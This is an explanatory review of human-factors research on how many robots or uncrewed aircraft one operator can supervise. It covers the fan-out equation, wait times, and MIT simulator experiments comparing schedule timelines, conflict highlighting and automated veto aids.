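# Decision aids and the number of robots one person can supervise: the evidence from human experiments

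## Fan-out and the kinds of help an operator can be given

Many robots and uncrewed vehicles can work for minutes or hours without a person at the controls, but most still need someone to set their goals, watch them and step in when they get into trouble. Each uncrewed military aircraft has usually needed a crew of several people. Armed forces and companies want one person, the operator, to be in charge of several machines. Whether one person can do this depends on the machines and on the help that the operator's screen offers. The screen may show a schedule of coming tasks, a list of alarms or a suggestion about which robot to look at next, or it may come with software that makes a plan and acts on it.

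US rules for small civil drones forbid one person to fly more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. But *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, reports that one person supervised 100 robots of mixed types in field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, though the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

A person in charge of many robots uses supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching, and intervening now and then while automation does the continuous control. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe the control of an uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) as three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft flying, the next guides it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission and the payload, such as sensors or weapons.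 Automation ran the innermost loop in every multi-vehicle study they compared, because a person who flies one aircraft by hand has little attention left for a second.

In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee (2007) put one person in charge of four simulated aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets on a timetable. The operator used a simulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with two screens. The left screen showed a map with the aircraft, the targets (high, medium or low priority) and hazard areas that grew, moved, vanished or appeared without warning. The right screen showed the status of each aircraft, a schedule, and a chat window in which commanders asked questions.

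The aircraft follow their planned routes unaided. They arm and fire only when the operator gives the order, and an aircraft at a holding point keeps circling until the operator sends it off. If a hazard appears across a route, the operator has to redraw the route. If an aircraft is going to be late, the operator can request a later time for the target. Approval is almost certain 15 minutes before the deadline and impossible at the deadline, and a delay at one target may make the aircraft late for all later targets. The operator's work is hardest when two aircraft need something at once.

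### The fan-out equation

Fan-out is the number of robots one operator can handle effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) tied it to two durations. Neglect time is how long the operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level. They give the example of a very simple robot that drives in whatever compass direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is the time to the next obstacle, which is long in open country and short in a wood.

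Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reach the equation by counting. Suppose the operator has just finished with one robot. Until that robot's neglect time runs out, the operator is free for others, and can serve as many of them as there are interaction times in one neglect time. Adding back the robot at the start gives

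fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 300 seconds and an interaction time of 60 seconds, an operator can attend to five other robots while the first runs unattended, so the fan-out is 6. Olsen and Goodrich get the same result by taking the reciprocal of the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, which here is 60 seconds in every 360, or one sixth.

Six robots at 60 seconds each fill the whole 360-second cycle, so this operator has no free time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Capping this operator's busy time at 70% would reduce the number of robots from six to four.

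The equation also rests on assumptions that real teams seldom meet. Crandall and colleagues state that the robots must be identical and independent. They call robots independent when no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. For mixed teams, they instead test whether each robot's neglect time leaves the operator enough time to serve the rest of the team. The operator must also notice every need immediately. Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an ideal upper bound, since real operators overlook things and can solve only one hard problem at a time, which leaves robots waiting.

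Newer work still assumes that ideal operator. Fleet-DAgger directs scarce human attention to the robots in a fleet that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. It assumes that supervisors can switch between robots immediately, according to the survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026). Averages can also mislead. In one case, *Reverse to Advance* (Qiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 2,472 seconds of autonomous work by a robot arm against 21 seconds of human intervention. Those figures give a fan-out of more than 100 when put into the fan-out equation. Qiao and colleagues more cautiously estimate that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time, and they warn that such averages set no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

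### Two ways to a higher number

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. In the example, doubling neglect time from 300 to 600 seconds raises fan-out from 6 to 11, and so does halving interaction time from 60 to 30 seconds.

More capable robots raise fan-out because they can be left alone for longer. In an urban search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not, both calculated from the share of time that participants spent dealing with the robot. A decision aid is any display or software that helps the operator decide what to do next or that prepares the decision. Better decision aids shorten interaction time or the wait before an interaction begins.

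The two durations are not independent, however. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the orders would take so much effort that the operator would end up worse off. Neglect time also goes up if the robot simply drives more slowly, but then it takes longer to arrive. Neglect time depends on trust too, because people who doubt a robot step in long before they need to.

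Olsen and Goodrich report preliminary experiments in which the effort per interaction rose with the number of robots. Suppose an interaction takes 40 seconds plus 4 seconds of searching for every robot in the team. With five robots, an interaction takes 60 seconds and the equation gives a fan-out of six. With six robots, it takes 64 seconds and the fan-out falls to 5.7, so the operator can no longer supervise all six. An interaction time measured with a small team will therefore tend to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise.

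### Where an aid can save time

Olsen and Goodrich split an interaction into choosing a robot, regaining context, working out a solution and giving the command. Most of the effort is mental, and moving a mouse or joystick is rarely the slow part, which is why a display can make a difference.

The operator spends no time choosing a robot if the software shows each one in turn, as a building's security system cycles through its cameras, but the robot in most trouble may then come up last. If the display shows all the robots and the operator picks one, the choice is better but takes longer. The software can also score how much each robot needs attention and send the operator to the one with the highest score. This is quick, but the choice is only as good as the score. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a bad wheel. If the score is based on lack of progress, the software will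 repeatedly send the operator back to that robot, when the right decision may be to abandon it.

Regaining context means finding out what the selected robot is doing and what has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich think this is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. A display can help by showing what the operator would otherwise have to remember, such as obstacles outside the robot's camera image. Automatically selecting the next robot may make regaining context harder, because an operator who did not choose the robot may not know why it is on the screen. The time saved in choosing a robot can then be lost in regaining context, and an experiment that times only the choice would not measure that loss.

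Software can help with the solution by proposing a route, which the operator then only has to check. A wrong proposal distracts the operator, who must then plan the route anyway. The last part, the command, is faster when the operator can state the result they want ("go round the building") instead of translating it into headings and speeds.

### Kinds of aid, by how much they decide

A timeline shows upcoming work and leaves the decisions to the operator. The plainest version in the MIT simulator used information already in the mission plan to show the next 15 minutes for each aircraft as a coloured bar. The operator could see when two busy periods were about to overlap but had to work out what to do about it.

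Alarm displays draw attention to robots that need help now. An open alarm list shows all of these robots and lets the operator choose among them, whereas a forced queue shows one at a time, in an order the software sets. *HELP* (2026), a paper on training robots with human corrections, describes a current example with two people supervising twelve robots. When a predictive model or a colleague on the floor marks a robot for takeover, the person with the remote controls gets a notification.

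Some aids go a step beyond an open list by ranking the robots' needs and recommending which robot to help next, though the operator may ignore the recommendation. A forced queue seems simpler but leaves the operator less freedom. Planning aids do more, drawing routes or dividing tasks across the team. They commonly use management by consent, in which the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the automation announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time, so an action can go ahead simply because the operator wasn't paying attention.

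This ordering follows a much older scale of ten levels of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a narrower set, and at level 4 a single suggestion. Level 5 is management by consent, and level 6 is management by exception. At levels 7 to 10 the computer decides and acts without the person's agreement.

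The scale grades decisions, so it poorly fits timelines and alarm lists, which present information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, avoid this problem by separating four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A timeline automates some of the analysis and leaves the decision to the operator.

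### Awareness, workload and the score

An aid can save time and still do harm, so experiments usually measure more than mission performance. One other measure is situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the MIT simulator, an operator might see that a hazard area has grown, understand that it now covers an aircraft's route, and foresee that the detour will make the aircraft late. Some researchers assess situation awareness by questioning the operator during the task, and others have an expert observer rate it.

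Xu, Garcia and colleagues (*FleetScape*, 2026) asked such questions of six professional drone pilots, who supervised simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset. A drone needed help about every 263 seconds and manual control took about 38 seconds, a ratio of roughly seven. The pilots kept their awareness with 5 to 10 drones, but in larger fleets they shifted to reacting to problems. This fits the simple arithmetic reasonably well, although six pilots is a very small sample.

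Workload is the demand a task places on the operator. Researchers measure it by the share of time the operator is busy, by performance on a secondary task (such as the chat questions in the MIT simulator) or, most often, by questionnaire, usually the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a session, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the six ratings are combined into one score, in some versions with weights. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 non-military studies of one person with several robots; 22 measured workload, and 18 of those used NASA-TLX. They add that such questionnaires seem less sensitive to changes in the task.

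Awareness, workload and performance do not always improve together. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), automating the choice between options in a control task lowered workload and raised awareness but improved performance only slightly. An operator who feels less burdened may be able to supervise another robot, or may just be more comfortable.

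Comparisons across studies suggest that operators can supervise more robots when their aids make more of the decisions. In the set of studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assembled, operators handled four or five vehicles when they had some automated navigation and approved the mission decisions themselves. They handled eight to twelve only when the automation could navigate without asking for approval. This is weak evidence about any particular aid, because Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies with other aims, and because the tasks differed greatly. The figure of twelve, for example, comes from one-way missiles, which leave little time for anyone to intervene.

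A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of an aid, but often with a fixed team size. The MIT simulator always had four aircraft, so its scores can show that people did better with four, but not whether they could have handled a fifth. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski found that about half of their 35 studies examined the ratio of robots to operators, and that few looked for the point at which another robot stops helping. Each kind of aid therefore has to be judged on whether it raises the number of robots one person can handle or only improves the score with a fixed number.

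## How experiments measure the number of robots a person can handle

The number of robots one person can handle depends partly on how researchers measure it. They can give the operator more robots than anyone could manage and count how many are working at any moment. They can repeat a mission with teams of different sizes and look for the size at which the score stops rising. Or they can time the operator with a single team size and use those times to calculate how many robots the operator could handle. The last method takes the least work, but researchers using it never test the operator with a larger team.

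### Counting the robots at work

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) gave each participant far more robots than the researchers thought reasonable, checked at regular intervals which ones were active, and took the average number of active robots as the fan-out. They had considered adding robots until the score stopped improving, but decided that it would take too long. If the answer might lie anywhere between 4 and 12 robots, each team size needs its own sessions, with enough people for a reliable average, and a realistic mission lasts from 20 minutes to several hours.

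Participants used 18 robots to search a simulated maze for ten targets. The screen showed only the parts of the maze that robots had visited, and participants directed each robot by dragging a marker to its next goal. The simplest type of robot drove straight at the goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A second type bounced off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, and a third planned a path around obstacles within sensor range. Participants raced in groups of eight for prize money. In earlier sessions without prizes, some people had made little effort, and measured fan-out was often low even though video recordings showed that they could have done better.

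With the same controls, fan-out was 1.46 for the simple robots, 2.94 for the bouncing robots and 5.11 for the planning robots. In a separate competition, Olsen and Wood cut the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so participants had to scroll to see the whole maze.

| Robot | Fan-out, whole maze on screen | Fan-out, scrolling | Interaction effort, whole maze on screen | Interaction effort, scrolling |
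|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 4.48 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 3.97 | 2.88 | 3.63 |

Scrolling lowered fan-out by 23% for the simple robots, 16% for the bouncing robots and 22% for the planning robots. This directly measures an interface's effect on fan-out, not just on the score with a fixed team. The robots' abilities had a much larger effect, with fan-out three and a half times as high for planning robots as for simple ones. That comparison depends on how much Olsen and Wood changed the screen and the robots, so it isn't a general rule. They also made the display worse rather than adding an aid, and an aid might not raise fan-out by as much as scrolling lowered it.

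Scrolling reduced the number of working robots by more than one with planning robots, but by only about a third of a robot with simple ones. The fan-out equation predicts this difference, because a change in interaction time multiplies fan-out instead of adding or removing a fixed number of robots. A better display should therefore help an operator most when the robots are already capable.

Olsen and Wood could not time interactions directly, since most of an interaction takes place in the operator's head. They calculated the table's figures for interaction effort by dividing activity time by fan-out. Activity time runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Because the calculation uses fan-out, the higher effort with scrolling does not independently confirm the lower fan-out. The equation can be properly tested only by changing the robots and keeping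 the interface the same. If the equation is correct, the effort should then stay constant.

All three types of robot took the same effort when the whole maze was on the screen, as far as the statistics could show. This was also true in a maze with fewer obstacles, where the fan-out for planning robots rose to 9.09. With scrolling, the simple robots took clearly more effort than the other two types. At a fan-out of 1.12, the operator was driving a single robot almost all the time, and Olsen and Wood saw that people spent that time entering commands and did very little planning.

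The effort also fell when the robots moved faster. As the bouncing robots went from the slowest setting to the fastest, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and the effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood attributed the drop in effort to monitoring and switching between robots, which take less time when fewer robots are moving. Interaction time therefore depends on the number of robots as well as the display, and an aid that helps with five robots may do less for someone with two.

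Activity time differs from neglect time because a robot may keep working while the operator deals with it. If it works throughout the interaction, activity time equals neglect time plus interaction time, and dividing by interaction time gives the fan-out equation of the previous section. If it stands still during the interaction, fan-out is one lower, because the robot that has the operator's attention is not active. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time with no operator present, by placing a robot at random and timing how long it ran. The resulting figures were much too high, because real operators redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, and set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots with long ones.

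The number of active robots is an imperfect measure of how much an aid helps. A robot in this maze counts as active whenever it is moving, so software that sent robots to poor destinations would raise the count. The task itself can also lower the count. When all the robots started in one corner, they got in each other's way, and when participants could see the whole maze from the start, there was too little work for a large team. Even in the hidden maze, the number of active robots fell as the targets ran out.

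### Adding robots until the score stops rising

Experiments that vary the team size relate fan-out to mission results. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) reports one such experiment, which used a simulator called RESCU (Research Environment for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles). After three practice missions, each of the 16 participants ran eight-minute missions with two, four, six and eight robots, in varying order.

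The operator sends robots into a building to collect 22 objects. The map of the building starts blank and fills in as the robots explore. When a robot reaches an object, the operator has to find a particular US city on a map before the robot can pick the object up. This search stands in for examining camera images. The robot then has to leave through one of two exits. Any robot still inside after eight minutes counts as lost, and the score is the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

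The number of objects fetched peaked at about six robots, while losses rose with every increase in team size, so scores were best with four to six robots. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, had found the same range in a separate RESCU experiment with 12 people. They point out that the best team size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object, so it may be four if robots are expensive and six or more if they are cheap. They also found that larger teams fetched objects from deeper in the building, but the score doesn't reflect this gain because it counts all objects equally.

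An operator with eight robots could leave two outside and should then do about as well as with six. Crandall and Cummings (2008) note in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that the score should in that case level off after six robots rather than fall. Three of the 16 operators did leave robots unused, but most did not. In the first minute, the average operator sent more than six of the eight robots into the building, apparently unable to tell that using fewer would bring a higher score.

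Operators also overestimated how many pick-ups they could finish before the deadline, and kept sending robots in towards the end of the mission. In the last minute they noticed the mistake and hurriedly turned robots round without an object, often too late. With two robots they made the same mistake but usually had time to correct it. The display may have encouraged them to keep sending robots in, because it showed an alert for any robot without a task, which would have made a robot deliberately kept in reserve look like a problem.

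The fall in performance from six robots to eight thus reflects poor judgement about how many robots to use, as well as a limit on attention. A decision aid that told operators to keep two of the eight robots outside could remove the fall without enabling anyone to handle more than six.

The task itself can also cause performance to peak at a certain number of robots. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, ran an online game in which players pushed an object through a maze with 1 to 500 robots that all obeyed the same command. Players finished fastest with about 130. Becker and colleagues suggest that the relative sizes of the robots, the obstacles and the object produced the peak. Divided attention is an unlikely explanation, because steering 500 robots took the same key presses as steering 130.

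Researchers also have to vary team size separately from everything else. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones relatively manageable and more than six harder, but the larger numbers came in later phases of the scenario. Fatigue or a busier mission could account for some of the difference.

The number an experiment finds also applies only to the job its operators did. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones when the job was monitoring their technical health. The researchers then ran a second study with mission and payload control, because a real mission involves more than monitoring.

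### Missiles and the busy-time limit

Missiles that fly themselves require less from the operator than RESCU's robots, and one person can handle more of them. Cummings (2004) describes a simulator in which a controller of Tomahawk cruise missiles follows the missiles and their targets on a map and redirects missiles as the combat situation changes. In an experiment on this kind of retargeting, 42 US Navy personnel handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles while doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, their situation awareness and their performance on three separate measures were significantly worse. The limit for this task appears to lie between 12 and 16 missiles. In studies of air traffic controllers, performance declined similarly as the number of aircraft rose from 10 or 11 to 17.

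The missile experiment also supported the 70% limit on busy time. Designers can use this limit to estimate capacity without testing every team size. In the example from the previous section, an operator could handle four robots within the limit. An aid that cuts interaction time from 60 seconds to 30 reduces each robot's share of the operator's time from one sixth to one eleventh, which raises the number of robots to seven.

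Cummings and Mitchell object that busy time is a crude measure because it lumps together everything an operator does with a robot. It also leaves out robots whose trouble the operator has not noticed. An operator watching the wrong part of the screen may have a low busy time while two robots stand still, and anyone estimating capacity from busy time would then conclude that the operator could handle more robots.

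### Predicting capacity from timings

Cummings and Mitchell's own method adds the time that robots spend waiting for help. They count two kinds of wait. In a queueing wait, several robots need help at once, and the operator helps them one after another without a pause. In an unnoticed wait, a robot needs help but the operator, though not busy, does not realise it. A robot also waits while the operator thinks after selecting it, but they count this as interaction time.

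If a robot has to wait before the operator attends to it, getting it back to work takes the wait time as well as the interaction time. The sum of the two therefore replaces interaction time in the original equation:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell applied this to recordings of 12 people who each supervised four simulated aircraft with one of four kinds of scheduling aid. Unnoticed waits averaged 264 seconds and queueing waits 35 seconds. An unnoticed wait typically began when someone forgot to order an aircraft to fire and left it circling, or let an aircraft fly into a hazard area without trying to redirect it. If thinking time within interactions is counted as waiting, unnoticed waits made up 63% of the total in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. If this holds elsewhere, an aid that shows the operator which robot needs attention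 could save more time than one that speeds up commands.

In the harder sessions, including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid. The drop was smallest with automation that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it, but overlooked aircraft still reduced predicted capacity by about a third.

These percentages are differences between two formulas applied to the same four-aircraft recordings, not counts of aircraft that anyone managed or failed to manage. Cummings and Mitchell call the result an upper limit, not an exact prediction. Only three people used each kind of aid, so the differences between aids are also uncertain.

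The formula can still show how an aid could reduce fan-out. In an invented case with a neglect time of 300 seconds and interaction and wait times of 60 seconds each, fan-out is 300 / 120 + 1, or 3.5. If an aid halves interaction time to 30 seconds but takes up so much of the operator's attention that the average wait doubles to 120 seconds, fan-out falls to 300 / 150 + 1, or 3.0. The equation without waits would have shown a rise from 6 to 11. An aid that saves 30 seconds per interaction raises fan-out only if it adds less than 30 seconds of waiting.

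Two problems make the formula's prediction less reliable. First, wait time depends on team size. Adding a sixth robot makes the other five queue for longer, so waits measured with four robots are a poor guide to waits with eight. Second, the formula counts some of the operator's time twice. When one robot queues while the operator helps another, the same minute counts as wait time for the first robot and interaction time for the second. Unnoticed waits are not double-counted, because the operator is idle during them. When queues are long, the double counting tends to make the prediction too low.

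### Predicted and measured numbers compared

Crandall and Cummings could check fan-out predictions directly in the 12-person RESCU experiment because they had both the timings and the scores for four team sizes. They predicted fan-out from the measurements at each team size and compared each prediction with the four to six robots at which operators had actually done best.

Estimates based on counting active robots rose with the number of robots supplied. With eight robots, the estimate was about four, which is reasonable, but with two robots it could not exceed two. Olsen and Wood's method requires a surplus of robots because otherwise the number supplied limits the estimate.

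The equation without waits had the same fault, and gave an answer in the right range only with data from the six- and eight-robot sessions. The cause was neglect time, which is supposed to be a property of the robot but grew sharply with team size. Operators with two robots used their spare time to correct small details of a robot's route, which ended the neglect period early. With more robots, they left each one alone until it reached its goal, and they chose goals deeper in the building, which took longer to reach. Interaction time differed by only 2.3 seconds between the smallest and largest teams.

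When Crandall and Cummings included wait time, the predictions became fairly consistent across team sizes but were lower than the number of robots operators actually managed. A fourth method, which uses the robots' performance as well as the timings, predicted three robots with data from three of the team sizes and five with data from the other. None of the four methods reliably predicted the measured number.

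Crandall and Cummings made better predictions with a simulation that also modelled which robot the operator would choose next and how long the choice would take. Its predictions followed the general trend of the scores but became less accurate as the predicted team size moved away from the measured one, especially when the measurements came from two-robot teams. One reason is that operators with larger teams less often chose the robot that, by Crandall and Cummings's estimate, most deserved attention, and a model built on two-robot sessions captures little of that difficulty.

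Small changes in an experiment can also make such models inaccurate. In a later RESCU experiment, a more sensitive mouse wheel cut the average map search from 20 to 15 seconds, and interactions took about 1.6 seconds longer when software chose the robot. The model by Crandall and colleagues matched the results only after they added both changes. A predicted fan-out for a decision aid is therefore best treated as a reason to test the aid with larger teams.

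### Crossing aids with team sizes

To find out whether an aid raises fan-out, researchers need to test several team sizes with and without the aid. Suppose that operators without an aid score 6, 9, 8 and 7 points with two, four, six and eight robots, so they do best with four. One aid raises the scores to 8, 11, 10 and 9, which improves performance at every team size but leaves the best number at four. A second aid gives scores of 6, 9, 11 and 10, which leaves the scores for two and four robots unchanged but moves the best number to six. An experiment that tested only four robots would show a benefit from the first aid and none from the second, even though only the second raises fan-out.

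Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, ran an experiment of this kind with RESCU. They divided 64 people into four groups of 16, and everyone worked with two, four, six and eight robots. The first group had software that marked two possible cities on the map, and one of the two was right about 70% to 75% of the time. In the second group, idle robots chose their own next destination and set off after 15 seconds unless the operator intervened. The third group had both kinds of help. The fourth had neither, and the unaided results described above come from that group.

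The marked cities shorten interaction time, by about five seconds per search in a separate test. Letting robots find their own next task mainly lengthens neglect time, because they can go longer without the operator. The experiment therefore covers both ways to raise fan-out, though only the marked cities are a decision aid in the narrow sense.

The kind of help had a significant effect on the number of objects collected, but in pairwise comparisons only the group with both kinds of help collected significantly more than the unaided group. Help made no significant difference to the number of robots lost. With all four groups combined, operators collected more objects with each increase in team size up to six robots, and about the same number with eight as with six.

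The pooled figures do not show whether the best team size changed, since a change in one group could disappear in the average, but other results suggest that it may have. The extra objects came mainly with the larger teams, and the best performance in the experiment came from operators who had both kinds of help and six or eight robots, whereas unaided operators did best with four to six. A model that Crandall, Cummings and Nehme built from the unaided group's data also suggests a change. In the 2008 version of their analysis, it predicted that both kinds of help together would raise the score by 16% with two robots and by 59% with eight. The model somewhat overestimated performance, predicting more objects and fewer losses at every team size than the operators achieved.

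This is better evidence for a rise in fan-out than any calculation from a fixed team of four, but it is incomplete. The gain came from combining the display with more independent robots, so it can't be credited to the display alone. Team sizes also went up in steps of two and stopped at eight. With both kinds of help, operators may have been able to use a ninth or tenth robot, but the experiment didn't test teams that large.

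## Timeline displays and schedule recommendations

A timeline can show an operator that two aircraft will need attention at the same time, and software can also suggest how to avoid the conflict. Researchers at MIT tested both kinds of aid in two experiments with the simulator described earlier, the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE). They gave different groups different aids, but every operator supervised four aircraft.

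### Four displays of one schedule

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give the fullest account of the first experiment. Each 30-minute session began with a finished plan for destroying 19 targets. At each target, the aircraft had a 10-second window to arm its weapon, then a 20-second window to fire. Some targets also required a damage assessment, in which the aircraft took pictures for 45 seconds after the strike. It did this on its own if the operator had scheduled it. If the operator kept to the plan and nothing unexpected happened, the aircraft would reach each target 30 seconds early.

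Every session included unexpected events that required replanning. Commanders added and removed targets, hazard areas appeared, and an aircraft with a fault had to return to base. The light session had seven of these events, one at a time and about three minutes apart. The heavy session had 13, some in groups of two or three within a minute. Every participant did both sessions, in varying order.

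The simulator granted or refused each request for a later deadline at random, with

probability of approval = 1 − e^(−t/450)

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. This gives 12% with one minute left, 49% with five minutes and 86% with fifteen. Participants did not know the formula, only that early requests had a better chance. An answer took five seconds to arrive, and an operator who got a refusal could ask again as often as they liked.

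Each participant saw the schedule in one of four forms. The simplest was a text table that listed each aircraft's firing windows and expected arrival times for up to four upcoming targets, and the next action the operator should take. The operator had to compare two clock times to see whether an aircraft would be late. Even this table was better than the dense printed orders that military staff work from, so every participant had some help.

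The plain timeline was the 15-minute display of coloured bars described earlier. Arming windows were yellow, firing windows red and damage assessments brown. A small black marker showed when the aircraft would reach the target. A marker to the right of the red block meant the aircraft would arrive too late, which the operator could see without having to work it out.

The highlighted timeline added predicted conflicts and suggested delays. A conflict was a period when two or more aircraft were due to arm, fire or assess damage at once. Software searched the schedule for these periods, left them in full colour and dimmed everything else. A grey box beside an aircraft's bar suggested which target to delay. The operator could ignore the suggestion, and had to request any delay personally. If the request succeeded, the suggested delay always removed that conflict but sometimes created another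 later in the schedule.

The veto aid used the plain timeline and also armed and fired the weapons automatically, which makes it a case of management by exception. Up to 30 seconds before each action, a countdown box appeared beside the timeline, and the operator could use it to cancel the action. The operator still had to reroute aircraft and check that each target was still valid.

Twelve people took part, three with each aid. Nine were serving Air Force officers or members of a military training programme for students, and nine of the twelve had some piloting experience. Participants trained for 90 to 120 minutes, and two needed an extra practice session to reach the required standard.

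### Scores in light and heavy sessions

The maximum score was 1,000. Operators earned points for completing damage assessments and for destroying targets, with more points for important and difficult targets. They lost points for striking the wrong target, flying through hazard areas and bringing aircraft home late.

Extra replanning clearly lowered the scores (p = 0.001). The overall difference between aids was less certain (p = 0.076). If the four aids were equally good, differences this large would still appear in about one in 13 experiments, and researchers usually require fewer than one in 20.

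In the light sessions no aid did significantly better than any other. In the heavy sessions the highlighted timeline had the lowest scores, although the researchers had expected its recommendations to help. Publications differ on how firm this result is. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that its scores were significantly below those for all three other aids. In their analysis of the same data, Mitchell and colleagues found that they were significantly below only those for the veto aid (p = 0.032). Cummings and colleagues later reported a significant difference between the highlighted timeline and the plain one (p = 0.027), but that comparison involves six people, three per aid, so one weak operator could account for much of the difference.

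At least five publications report on these 12 people, including the paper whose capacity predictions appear in the previous section. Together they count as one experiment, so the evidence is weaker than the number of publications makes it look. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the recommendations helped, but weaker reason to believe that they did harm.

Operators scored no better with the plain timeline than with the text table, but the timeline seemed to free some of their attention. Mitchell and colleagues timed how quickly operators answered commanders' questions in the chat window, a task they were told to put last. Operators took longer to answer with the table than with the plain timeline (p = 0.001) or the highlighted one (p = 0.017). Of the first experiment's results, this one bears most directly on fan-out, although spare attention in a chat task may not be enough to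 cover a fifth set of deadlines.

The veto aid did not free attention in the same way. Its users answered no faster than people with the table, even though the software did all the arming and firing for them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators had to work harder to keep track of events they took no part in, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

In *Mitigation of human supervisory control wait times through automation strategies*, a thesis on the same experiment, Mitchell judged the plain timeline the best aid overall because it had no major drawback. The veto aid scored higher on several measures, but its users struck more wrong targets.

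### Chasing distant conflicts

The researchers attribute the poor scores with the highlighted timeline to the delay button. People with this aid requested more delays than the others, although this difference too was only marginally significant. Cummings and Brzezinski (2010) later reported in *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* that people with the aid requested more than twice as many delays as people with no automated support.

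Many of these requests tried to resolve conflicts that might never have happened. The software's predictions were fairly reliable for the next five minutes but much less so for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, because any change of plan in between could move the aircraft's arrival times. The display highlighted near and distant conflicts in the same way. In the light sessions, operators allowed for the difference in reliability. Under pressure, they treated all the conflicts as equally likely and tried to clear the whole schedule, neglecting aircraft that needed immediate attention.

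Operators also kept asking after a refusal, often until the last possible moment. Mitchell and colleagues attributed this to people's tendency to overestimate small probabilities, but the formula suggests that persistence was more reasonable than it looks. If the simulator decided each request independently, five requests made between 60 and 40 seconds before a deadline had about a 43% chance that at least one would be granted, compared with 12% for the first alone. But making them would keep the operator on one target for longer than a 20-second firing window. Operators had no rule for when to give up, and they would have done better to abandon some targets and get the aircraft to the next one on time.

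Even a successful request to delay a target could make the aircraft late for subsequent targets. The recommendation showed which target to delay but not how the delay would affect the rest of the schedule, and operators often discovered the resulting problems much later.

Cummings and colleagues add that the display emphasised the less serious kind of problem. A late aircraft will miss its target unless somebody acts, whereas a conflict only means that the operator will be busy and may still manage both jobs. The display showed conflicts in full colour but marked a late arrival only with a small black marker slightly out of place. Cummings and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which conflicts prompted delay requests, the requests added work, and the busier operators relied even more on whatever stood out.

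The timings fit this account. With the highlighted timeline, aircraft in trouble spent less time waiting while the operator worked on them than with the table or the plain timeline. In the heavy sessions, however, they waited unnoticed for longer than with the veto aid (p = 0.046). The highlighted timeline seems to have shortened individual interactions while drawing attention away from aircraft that needed it. As the previous section showed, shortening interactions in this way can lower fan-out.

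The plain timeline had a milder form of the same problem. Mitchell and colleagues saw that people with either the plain or the highlighted timeline scheduled their work almost entirely from it and seldom looked at the map on the other screen. Some flew aircraft straight through hazard areas. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed a firing window, but the aircraft was circling over a different target. People with the text table constantly looked back and forth between the screens to compare the times in the table with a clock on the map screen, which kept them aware of the map.

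Ratings of situation awareness followed the same pattern as the scores, with the highlighted timeline lowest in the heavy sessions, but they add little independent support. They depended on entries into hazard areas, idle time at targets, missed targets and completed replanning, so anyone who scored badly was likely to get a low awareness rating as well. Mitchell and colleagues had planned to measure awareness through the chat questions, but the answers did not agree with the observers' ratings, and they kept only the ratings.

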